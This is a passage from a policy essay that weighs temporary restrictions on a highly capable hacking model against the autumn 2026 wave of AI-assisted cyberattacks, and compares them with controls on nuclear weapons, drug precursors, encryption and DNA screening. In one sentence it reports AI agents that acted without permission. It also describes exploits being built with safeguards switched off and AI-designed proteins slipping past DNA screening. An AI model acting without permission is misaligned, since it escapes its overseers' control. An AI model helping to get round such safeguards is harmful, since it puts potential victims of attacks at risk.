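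Other proposals would add more safeguards. Shortly before the directive, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block models that pose unacceptable risks "in light of third-party assessment", with measures to prevent favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, provided the executive discloses the restriction and the developer can challenge it in court. It describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these problems.

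| Power or proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | What appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department letter | Commerce Secretary | The government's own assessment, which it can keep secret | A lawsuit on narrow grounds |
| June executive order | NSA director for which models qualify; officials and developers together for early partners | Classified tests of hacking ability | None in the order |
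| EU AI Act | European Commission | Developers' information and evaluations by the Commission or independent experts | EU courts |
| Remote Access Security Act | Commerce Department | As for the letter | As for the letter |
| Amodei's proposal | The government | Outside assessment | Protections against arbitrary decisions |
| Center for American Progress' proposal | The executive, temporarily | Subject to mandatory disclosure | Courts, and possibly an override by Congress |

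A good law would probably combine the speed of the American letter with the hearing and appeal available in Europe. Congress could let officials suspend a model for a week and require them to show a judge their evidence to extend the suspension, in private if the evidence was classified. It could also require officials to compare the model with others already available. Anthropic pointed to GPT-5.5 on the first evening of the ban, so a judge could have asked the government about that comparison within days, but the rules in force in June never required the government to answer.

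## Did defenders use the time that restriction bought?

Defenders used some of the time. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic's partners found thousands of serious software flaws before open-weight models caught up. But by November 2026, maintainers of free software had fixed only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. AI-assisted attacks also rose that autumn. The attacks that investigators have described mostly relied on old weaknesses and cheap models that nobody had restricted.

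### Adaptation buffers

A restriction that will eventually fail can still be useful if people prepare while it lasts. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner introduced the term "adaptation buffer" for this period, when defenders already know what malicious actors will soon be able to do.

Toner, an AI policy researcher, agrees that advanced AI could help people carry out catastrophic attacks, but disagrees that governments should try indefinitely to stop such models from spreading. Her main reason is that the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling. A government can track who is able to build the world's best model by watching a few companies with enormous data centres. But to stop people from using AI to attack a power grid, it has to restrict access to a fixed level of ability, which more people can afford every year.

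She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants but would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* similarly argues that even real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and were enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

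This is an argument against permanent restriction, but Toner supports temporary restriction. Keeping a new ability private for some months or years lengthens the buffer. So does forecasting a dangerous ability, because people can start preparing earlier. She doesn't promise the buffer will be long enough. Several threats might arrive at once, infrastructure companies might be very hard to reform, or someone might find a way to make already downloaded models much better at hacking.

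*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) sorts the preparations by whether they help society avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it when it happens, or remedy the damage afterwards. For a cyberattack on a hospital, police could arrest the people selling the attack tools, and the hospital could install security updates and keep offline copies of its records so that it can recover. The paper recommends that governments put more effort into such measures alongside restrictions on AI itself.

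### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Project Glasswing was an attempt to use an adaptation buffer, mostly by improving defences. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in just over six weeks. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

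Companies like these own their code and employ people to repair it. The update gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

Much more is known about open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 such projects itself. The model lists possible flaws, an outside security firm tries to reproduce them, and Anthropic or the firm reports the real ones to the maintainers, who write the fix. Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers without the outside check. The table combines the May figures from Anthropic and the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) with those on Anthropic's *coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026).

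| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog also grew. Between the two dates, maintainers patched about three flaws a day while Anthropic reported about 21. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the existing backlog. The true backlog is somewhat smaller, since some reports are mistaken and maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it.

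Outside firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, so most of the model's discoveries were probably real, but some were less serious than Anthropic's early announcements implied. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the company's public ledger about five months into the project. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. He also found 202 fixes in the ledger, while the dashboard showed 421. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but Anthropic has since corrected its own figures. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals fell in November because many of the reported findings were duplicates.

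The main obstacle was a shortage of people to check and repair flaws. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic product patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already public. Those flaws may have been easier to fix, but the comparison suggests that giving maintainers more help would have done more for open-source software than giving more people Mythos Preview.

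### From a patch to a protected computer

A patch protects a computer only once someone installs it. By convention, researchers who find a flaw keep the details secret for 90 days or, if a patch comes out sooner, until about 45 days after the patch. Repairs take two weeks on average, so the details of a typical serious flaw would become public about two months after the report, well within a buffer of four to seven months. The longer delays come before the report, while a finding waits for someone to check it, and after the patch, while owners put off installing it. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, so it doesn't measure how many computers are still vulnerable.

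Releasing a patch also creates a danger, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* tested how well AI can turn patches into exploits. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, without access to the source code. Anthropic's public models could build some exploits too when the company switched off their safeguards.

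Early access therefore helps defenders most if attackers still lack a model that is good at writing exploits when the resulting patches come out. Otherwise, attackers can study each patch and try to exploit the flaw it fixes before defenders install it.

One such race began in October 2026, after researchers used AI to find two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. The flaws, together known as php2shell, had existed for about ten years. *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA at first saw no sign of attacks. Five days later, CISA listed the flaws as under active attack and gave civilian federal agencies three days to fix them.

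Installing updates that quickly is hard because an organisation has to check that a patch won't break its systems. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI had made old flaws easier to find and exploit but had not sped up defence. He thinks AI may eventually apply urgent patches automatically. *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), from Britain's NCSC, had already advised organisations to get ready for a flood of updates. By December the NCSC wanted them to patch within hours and connect fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

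### The attacks of autumn 2026

Security specialists called October 2026 "Black October". The name covered newly discovered flaws such as php2shell, attacks by people using AI, AI agents that acted without permission, and ordinary human mistakes. Defenders also made progress that month. Linux developers, for example, patched over 1,000 flaws in the kernel, which left fewer for attackers to find.

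Evidence of more attacks took longer to appear. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in late September that software makers had issued patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. British officials were still saying much the same on 3 November, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

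Google's figures suggested an earlier increase. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded on 30 September that AI was measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws. Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reported that exploitation had grown by almost 100%. Google and the NCSC may have counted different things, since the number of exploited flaws can rise without an equal rise in the number of victims.

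On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide, including governments and law enforcement, since at least October (*Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government*, 2026). The alert uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. The FBI gave no count of incidents, and people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks (ThreatRoundup's *FBI*, 2026). US officials also said that China-affiliated hackers had most likely carried out recent hacks of the CIA and the FBI, with the help of AI (PYMNTS's *US Officials Link Recent CIA and FBI Hacks to Chinese Operatives*, 2026).

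In mid-November, Microsoft 365 went down, US authorities halted flights nationwide for hours, and several large banks had outages. The FBI had just warned about ARTEX, an AI hacking tool, but *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking it to these disruptions.

### Which models did the attackers use?

The best evidence about attackers' tools comes from ARTEX, a free program that takes a goal written in ordinary language and directs AI agents to carry out the steps of a break-in. Its developer released it in July 2026 and said it was for authorised security testing. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes some intrusions that went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers used ARTEX to steal roughly 67,000 people's personal information from financial institutions.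 *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) also cites a Wall Street Journal report linking the tool to hacks in Japan.

In its first alert, the FBI also said that an attack on customers of ConnectWise, a software company, had given the intruders access to more than 2,250 other organisations. A later copy, reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), mentions only attempted sign-ins at those organisations, so the early figure probably overstated the damage.

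ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user has to connect it to one. It works with Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and cheaper alternatives. Investigators analysed copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled and found that Chinese models were the most common and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. These models were capable and cheap, and had no observable safeguards against requests that looked like security testing.

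DeepSeek publishes the weights for its models, but the FBI's description doesn't establish whether the attackers ran the models themselves or paid a hosting company, which could have blocked the attacks. The NCSC's remark about open models and illegal resellers, quoted earlier, leaves a similar question open. Nothing in the FBI's description of ARTEX suggests that attackers had a restricted model such as Mythos Preview. But the evidence is biased, because careful attackers are less likely to leave their tools where investigators can examine them.

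According to Martin, the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses being exploited were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no capability they would otherwise lack. The tools did make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. An agent can check every forgotten password and unprotected connection in a network, and it learns at once from failed attempts. The agency said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It added that current tools are noisy, so they are easy to detect, although future ones may not be.

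ARTEX also spread after its developer tried to withdraw it. He removed it from GitHub, a website for sharing code, on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version remained available. One search of internet records up to 24 November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control pages, and 7,596 of them first appeared after the removal. Some of the pages belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "fine"?

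Shortly before Black October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected more security incidents but no sudden jump in danger. He pointed to GLM-5.3, Zhipu's open-weight model, which he considered about as capable as Mythos Preview. Its weights had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence of new harm.

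When Lambert (2026) returned to the subject on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. "Fine" now seemed to him the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how companies maintain their software, and he gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability. He still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing.

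He also explained why a dangerous discovery may not lead directly to disaster. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox. A criminal with the same exploit would still have to get victims to visit the page, use the stolen files and avoid detection.

Lambert's comparison has a weakness he could not easily avoid. GLM-5.3 came out after defenders had spent several months repairing software with Mythos Preview and other models. Weights published in April would have reached attackers before most of those repairs. If GLM-5.3 did little damage in September, that may be because the restriction on Mythos Preview had worked.

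In June, Epoch AI examined whether people were exaggerating Mythos Preview's abilities, and considered finding flaws separately from exploiting them. On a combined index of about 15 tests, mostly of exploit writing, the model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and that its release caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that some comparisons used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and that others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

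It was less certain that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In April, the number of serious flaws published by 21 major organisations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so greater spending could explain much of the rise. In curl, a widely used program already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw.

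The case for the restriction is therefore narrower than Anthropic's announcement suggested. Attackers could already use other models to look for flaws, but the restriction kept them from using the model that was best at writing exploits while defenders were installing patches. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin was undecided. He had said in April that the model would be "an actual disaster" in criminal hands, but later put the chance that its abilities had been overstated at 50%.

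### Was the window useful or too short?

The favourable reading is that early access let defenders fix flaws that attackers would otherwise have found. Mozilla's 271 repairs protect everyone who updates Firefox, including people outside Glasswing, which is a good reason to give the makers of widely used software access first. The partners, about 50 in all, are a tiny share of the organisations that attackers might target, but they make a much larger share of the software those organisations run. The NCSC also saw attackers using old weaknesses instead of a mass of previously unknown ones, which fits this reading.

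On the unfavourable reading, the window was too short and too few people could use it. Anthropic later gave access to about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, but most of the open-source flaws that the model found had still not reached a maintainer by November. The window may also have been shorter than the comparison with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to publish its weights two weeks later. If GLM-5.3 was close enough to Mythos Preview to end the window, defenders had less than five months.

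New AI hacking capabilities also arrive before defenders have dealt with the previous ones. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimated in February that the length of hacking task AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the best hosted models would be able to complete tasks about two to three times as long by the end of a four-to-seven-month buffer. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend.

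Neither reading accounts for how little the known autumn attacks depended on Mythos-level ability. A longer restriction on Mythos Preview would not have stopped someone from using ARTEX with a cheap DeepSeek model to find an exposed password, and early access would not have helped a victim who had ignored that password for years. The useful preparation for such attacks was basic security work that organisations could have done before April. The restriction looks more valuable against skilled attackers who need new exploits, but there is little public evidence about what those attackers did.

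The most direct evidence for deciding between the readings would be the share of flaws exploited by attackers that Glasswing had already found. This can be partly checked with Anthropic's ledger, where the company lists a fingerprint of each finding before publishing the details, so that anyone can later confirm that the two match. However, some dates in the ledger rely on Anthropic's own records, and Garrity found that the company had updated it only twice in about five months.

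It would also help to know how often two models find the same flaw. If they usually do, repairing what Mythos Preview finds removes much of what attackers would find with a similar model. Otherwise, attackers may still have many flaws to exploit after thousands of repairs. Garrity identified 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people had found some of the same flaws.

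Researchers could compare break-ins at Glasswing partners with those at similar organisations outside the programme, though the partners probably had better security to begin with. They would also need to know which patches each victim had installed at the time. For instance, if most victims of php2shell had not yet installed an available patch, a longer secrecy period after the patch might have helped them more than earlier discovery. Investigators could also publish which model attackers used in each case and how they got access to it.

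### Biology needs a longer buffer

A few months' delay helps defenders less in biology, because the defences take much longer to build. A software maintainer can write a patch in two weeks and send it to millions of computers at once. A vaccine needs laboratory work, human trials, factories and people to give the injections. Even with enormous funding, the first Covid-19 vaccines took about a year, which was exceptionally fast.

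Toner's suggestions for biosecurity include a universal flu vaccine, drugs that work against many viruses, stockpiles of protective equipment and better systems for detecting outbreaks. She is not a biosecurity expert and offers them only as a sketch. Most would take years, but they would also help against natural outbreaks, and many would work against any pathogen an attacker chose. Governments can therefore start before a particular AI model appears. She also suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could start sooner because it depends more on rules for suppliers than on new medicine.

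In 2025, she also thought the buffer for one biological danger had already begun. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, so governments had a clear enough warning to start preparing. If she was right, they have already had well over a year. In biology, a restriction as short as the one on Mythos Preview would give them time to tighten checks on suppliers and buy masks, but probably not to develop a vaccine.

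## How have leaky controls on other dangerous technologies performed?

Leaky controls on other dangerous technologies have had very uneven results. Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than President Kennedy feared in 1963, though researchers disagree about how much of that is due to the controls. A US crackdown on suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients halved hospital admissions related to the drug, but most of the effect was gone within 18 months. American limits on encryption exports failed to keep strong encryption from foreigners and left security holes that lasted into the 2010s. Companies that make DNA to order have fixed a serious gap in their screening, though a customer they turn away may find a competitor that doesn't screen.

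### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, Kennedy told reporters he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He also feared that a president in the 1970s might face 25, according to the American Presidency Project's transcript. The actual number by 1975 was six or seven, depending on whether India's one test made it a nuclear power. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* lists nine at the start of 2026. China, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have joined the four of 1963, which were the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain and France.

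Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and his figures described what might happen if the talks failed, so the difference between his 25 nuclear-armed countries and today's nine doesn't measure what controls achieved.

The main control on nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to build them, accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and get access to civilian nuclear technology. Supplier countries also restrict exports of equipment for enriching uranium (concentrating the form a bomb needs). *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that only North Korea has left the treaty and that no country has built a weapon while under its inspections. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

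The best-documented leak came from an insider, Abdul Qadeer Khan. He was a Pakistani engineer who worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s and took home European designs for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium. He used the designs in Pakistan's weapons programme and built a network that sold the technology abroad. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn lists Iran, North Korea and Libya as the network's customers.

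The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) describes Libya's dealings with Khan and his network. Libyan officials met Khan in January 1984 and turned him down because the work looked too demanding. They bought centrifuge information from his network around 1990 but thought it poor value. In 1997, they received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more, and by October 2000 they had successfully tested one. Libya then ordered 10,000 more advanced centrifuges, which the network arranged through businesses and other entities in 13 countries. Parts began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002, but the rotating parts never came. Libya renounced the programme a year later without having enriched any uranium.

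The network also gave Libya documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. The IAEA found no sign that Libya had acted on them and concluded that the country couldn't have made the components. The agency was more worried that much of the network's sensitive information, including some on weapon design, was in electronic files, which are easy to copy and pass on. Although investigators could seize centrifuges, they couldn't know how many copies of the files existed.

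Libya was the network's least capable customer. Iran was still installing centrifuges in 2008, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, and North Korea had tested a bomb in 2006. An export control that stops only buyers like Libya has much the same weakness as a chatbot filter that stops only novices.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that export controls no longer explain why so few countries have the bomb. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, examined centrifuge development in 20 countries. He found that nearly any state could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters could withhold. A secret centrifuge programme is also extremely hard to detect. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s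 and 1980s. More than a dozen countries developed the technology independently, and most of them, including Italy and Sweden, did not build weapons. He thinks they preferred good relations with the rest of the world, and that governments should pay more attention to why states want the bomb.

Statistical studies disagree about whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reduces proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 of them, of which six linked membership to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The treaty's effect is hard to isolate because governments choose whether to join. A country that never wanted a bomb will readily sign, so the fact that it doesn't build one afterwards isn't evidence that the treaty worked.

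In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around this by comparing members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member. At those rates, about half of non-members would pursue a weapon within a decade, compared with about 11% of members. Governments hide their nuclear ambitions, so the two groups may still have differed in ways the model did not account for. CSIS reports that such differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result, and calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far.

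Kemp and the treaty's defenders disagree less than they seem to. His evidence is against controls on equipment, and he counts the treaty among the norms that restrain countries. He also accepts that some states, including Libya, run research programmes badly, and that technical barriers make this worse. Export controls may therefore have delayed the least competent states, while politics restrained most of the capable ones. The delay in Libya was useful because Britain and the United States eventually persuaded Muammar Gaddafi to give up the programme before it had produced anything.

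### Methamphetamine ingredients

Makers of methamphetamine traditionally needed ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients of cold medicines. Only a few manufacturers supplied them, because both require large-scale industrial production. The US government tried to take advantage of this by controlling the ingredients instead of going after the finished drug.

In mid-1995, a US government crackdown on the chemicals used to make methamphetamine disrupted the supply so badly that the market changed almost at once. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) measured the effects.

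| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to its old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | Close to their old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell by 35% | Close to their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50% | Close to their old level within 18 months |

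Methamphetamine use among people arrested also fell by 55%. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, so the evidence that the crackdown reduced harm is much clearer for users than for everyone else.

A temporary reduction can still be large. If hospital admissions fell by half and then recovered evenly over 18 months, the crackdown prevented about four and a half months' worth of normal admissions. Use had been rising beforehand, so the crackdown may have prevented more.

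The study describes this as possibly the Drug Enforcement Administration's (DEA) greatest success in disrupting the supply of a major illegal drug. Its conclusion, reproduced in Shostack + Friends Blog's *It's hard to change a market* (2009), attributes the success to "a highly concentrated input supply market". The study says the approach would probably not work as well for cocaine or heroin, whose supply is less centralised.

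The methamphetamine market recovered because producers found other ingredients and suppliers. A 1988 law covered ephedrine and pseudoephedrine only as bulk powder, so producers turned to tablets. When a 1993 law restricted ephedrine tablets, they turned to pseudoephedrine in cold and diet pills. The Los Angeles Times article *Illegal Drug Makers Buying Up Sinus Pills From Stores* describes a Californian family whose three shops sold about 82,000 pounds of pseudoephedrine in less than a year. Laws in 1996 and 2000 limited larger sales of such pills but exempted blister packs. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) concludes that each federal measure pushed producers towards whatever source was still unregulated.

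Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states tried to close the remaining gap by regulating sales of cold medicine. They limited how much a customer could buy and made shops keep the medicine out of reach. Most required identification, and many had shops record buyers' names. Because the laws took effect at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that had them with states that didn't yet. The number of methamphetamine laboratories fell by 36%, but production within the United States fell by only about 25% because most of the closed laboratories were small. Methamphetamine didn't become more expensive, and workplace and hospital tests showed no significant change in use. Supplies from outside the state, including imports from Mexico, apparently replaced what the laboratories had made.

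The laws still did some good, since the laboratories produce toxic waste and can endanger people nearby, but they also inconvenienced every honest person with a cold. The number of closed laboratories is a misleading measure of success against drug use, just as the number of banned accounts doesn't measure how many attackers an AI company has stopped.

Over a longer period, production moved abroad. *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* cites DEA figures showing that the price of a pure gram of methamphetamine fell from $152 to $66 between 2007 and 2015, while purity rose from 56% to 92%. DEA's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment* describes Mexican cartels making the drug with ingredients from companies in China, whose sales American shops' logbooks don't cover.

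Controls on fentanyl ingredients are a more encouraging recent example. Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, became less pure throughout 2024, and a DEA report linked this to Mexican producers' difficulty in getting ingredients. Daily Fly's *DEA Report Finds Fentanyl Purity Falling, But no Less Dangerous* quotes the agency as saying that some Chinese suppliers had become wary because China was controlling more of these chemicals to comply with a United Nations treaty. The agency has no controlled comparison, and it warns that dealers also mix fentanyl with animal tranquillisers, so lower purity needn't mean fewer deaths. Still, the episode suggests that a control works better when the suppliers' country enforces it too.

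### Export-grade encryption

In the early 1990s, American companies could not legally export most products with strong encryption. An exportable product had to use keys so short that someone with a powerful computer could find them by trying every possibility. A common limit was 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion keys. A computer testing a million keys a second would try them all in about 13 days. With a 128-bit key, the same search would take about 10²⁵ years.

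The export rules could work only if strong encryption stayed in the United States, but encryption is mathematics that programmers in any country can turn into software. In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years deciding whether to prosecute him for exporting it and dropped the case in 1996. MIT Press had meanwhile published its source code as a book, because the export rules didn't cover printed books and a reader abroad could type or scan the code back into a computer.

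Companies that obeyed the rules had to sell weaker products to foreign customers, while criminals and hostile governments could use PGP. The United States may have gained useful intelligence from people who used the weak products, but it has published no figures that would let outsiders weigh that intelligence against the harm. In 2000, the Commerce Department relaxed the rules for mass-market and open-source software, according to a timeline in the talk *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*.

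Princeton CITP's *FREAK Attack* (2015) explains that the designers of SSL, the system that protected web connections, had added an "export mode" with weak encryption that either side of a connection could request. Websites kept supporting this mode long after the export rules, their only legal reason to do so, had ended.

In March 2015, a team led by Karthikeyan Bhargavan at the French institute INRIA disclosed FREAK, a flaw that let attackers exploit weak export-grade encryption (Lever, 2015). When a browser connects to a site, it first lists the kinds of encryption it supports. An attacker who controlled part of the connection could alter that message to ask for the export-grade kind. The site would agree, and many browsers accepted the weak key even though they had never asked for it. The attacker could then break the key and read or change the data passing between the browser and the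 site.

More than a third of sites with trusted security certificates were vulnerable to FREAK, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015). About 10% of popular sites were vulnerable. Researchers soon found two more flaws with the same origin: Logjam, which affected 8% of popular sites in May 2015, and DROWN, which affected 25% in March 2016. Americans were as exposed as anyone, although the rules had always let them use strong encryption.

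*A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) traces FREAK to the interaction between export and ordinary encryption. Programmers had implemented each correctly, but the combination let attackers switch a connection from one to the other. Repairs depended on thousands of website owners. Threatpost reported later in 2016 that only about 1% of servers still supported the kind of export encryption that Logjam needed. Repairs for DROWN were slower, and 16% of servers remained vulnerable, down from 33% when researchers discovered it. The owner might have to track down an old program on a forgotten server, possibly in another country.

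### Synthetic DNA

A laboratory can order DNA by sending the sequence to a company, which makes it and ships it. Many companies first use software to check whether the sequence resembles that of a dangerous organism or toxin, and may also check who the customer is. Most of this screening began voluntarily, so coverage is uneven. A company that screens pays for software and staff, and sometimes delays or loses an honest order. Competitors can save that money by not screening, and someone whose order is refused can try them next.

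The software can also miss dangerous sequences. Older programs looked mainly for close matches with known ones, but AI tools for designing proteins can suggest versions that differ from the original and might still work like it. To test whether the software would recognise such versions, researchers led by Microsoft generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins on a computer, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

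*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reported that thousands of the variants got past the screening software. Co-author Eric Horvitz of Microsoft said the affected systems were in use at DNA companies worldwide. Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the team worked with four companies to develop better detection methods. Updated software was in use by the time the study appeared, but it still misses a small fraction of the variants.

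The study is good evidence that friendly researchers can find a leak in a screening system and close most of it without the public first learning how to exploit it. It doesn't show how many of the suspicious designs would work in reality, because it tested only whether the software recognised them. It also doesn't show how many would-be attackers screening stops. Very few people attempt such attacks, so a fall in attempts would be almost impossible to see in the data, unlike a fall in methamphetamine admissions.

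### What separates the successes from the failures

The success of leaky controls seems to depend most on whether the technology needs a scarce physical ingredient. People can copy the encryption program PGP for free, but they have to get uranium, machines or chemicals from somewhere. Libya had bomb design documents and thousands of centrifuge parts, but it still had no working enrichment plant because it lacked the rotors. Encryption required no comparable part that the United States could withhold.

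Controls on an ingredient are less effective when anyone can buy it. The 1995 crackdown worked because a few companies supplied a large share of the market. A decade later, states were trying to police every pharmacy and supermarket, and foreign producers replaced whatever production was lost in America. Kemp's research suggests that centrifuges went through a similar change. Once ordinary machine tools were good enough to make them, a few specialist suppliers no longer controlled who could build one.

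Detection also helps, even when it's imperfect. Treaty inspectors can regularly examine declared nuclear sites, though they may miss a hidden centrifuge plant. A DNA company sees every sequence it receives. But a government that noticed someone using PGP, an exported encryption program, usually couldn't tell a dissident or bank from a criminal, and couldn't have taken the program away.

Agreement among states matters when suppliers can move between countries. Nearly every country has joined the NPT, so Khan's network had to hide its activities in many of the places where it operated. Methamphetamine producers needed only one large country with lax controls. China changed its treatment of fentanyl ingredients too recently for anyone to know how long the benefit will last, but the change addresses a problem that American rules on retail sales could not.

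Whether a leak can be repaired depends largely on who holds the thing that leaked. DNA companies run the screening software, so an update covers every later order. Owners of vulnerable websites could also fix FREAK, but each had to do so separately. Nobody could recall PGP or the electronic files from Khan's network. The methamphetamine laws fall in between, because Congress could close each gap but took several years to do so, and producers needed only months to find another.

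The table applies these five conditions to the four cases and to AI. "Strong" means that the condition helps the people running the control.

| Technology | Scarce physical ingredient | Few suppliers | Detectable use | Agreement among states | Repairable leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Strong | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| Methamphetamine ingredients in 1995 | Strong | Strong | Partial | Weak | Weak |
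| Encryption software | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Synthetic DNA | Partial | Partial | Partial | Weak | Strong |
| AI chips | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Hosted models | Partial | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Published weights | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |

AI chips score well because so few companies can make them. They score lower on detection because smugglers and rental companies hide who is using them, and on agreement because the countries that make chips cooperate far more than the countries that resell them. Washington can change a rule when it finds a gap, as it did for overseas rentals in November 2026, but the chips already in China stay there. The closest historical match, the 1995 crackdown, suggests that tighter enforcement could quickly have a large effect and that buyers would then look for another route.

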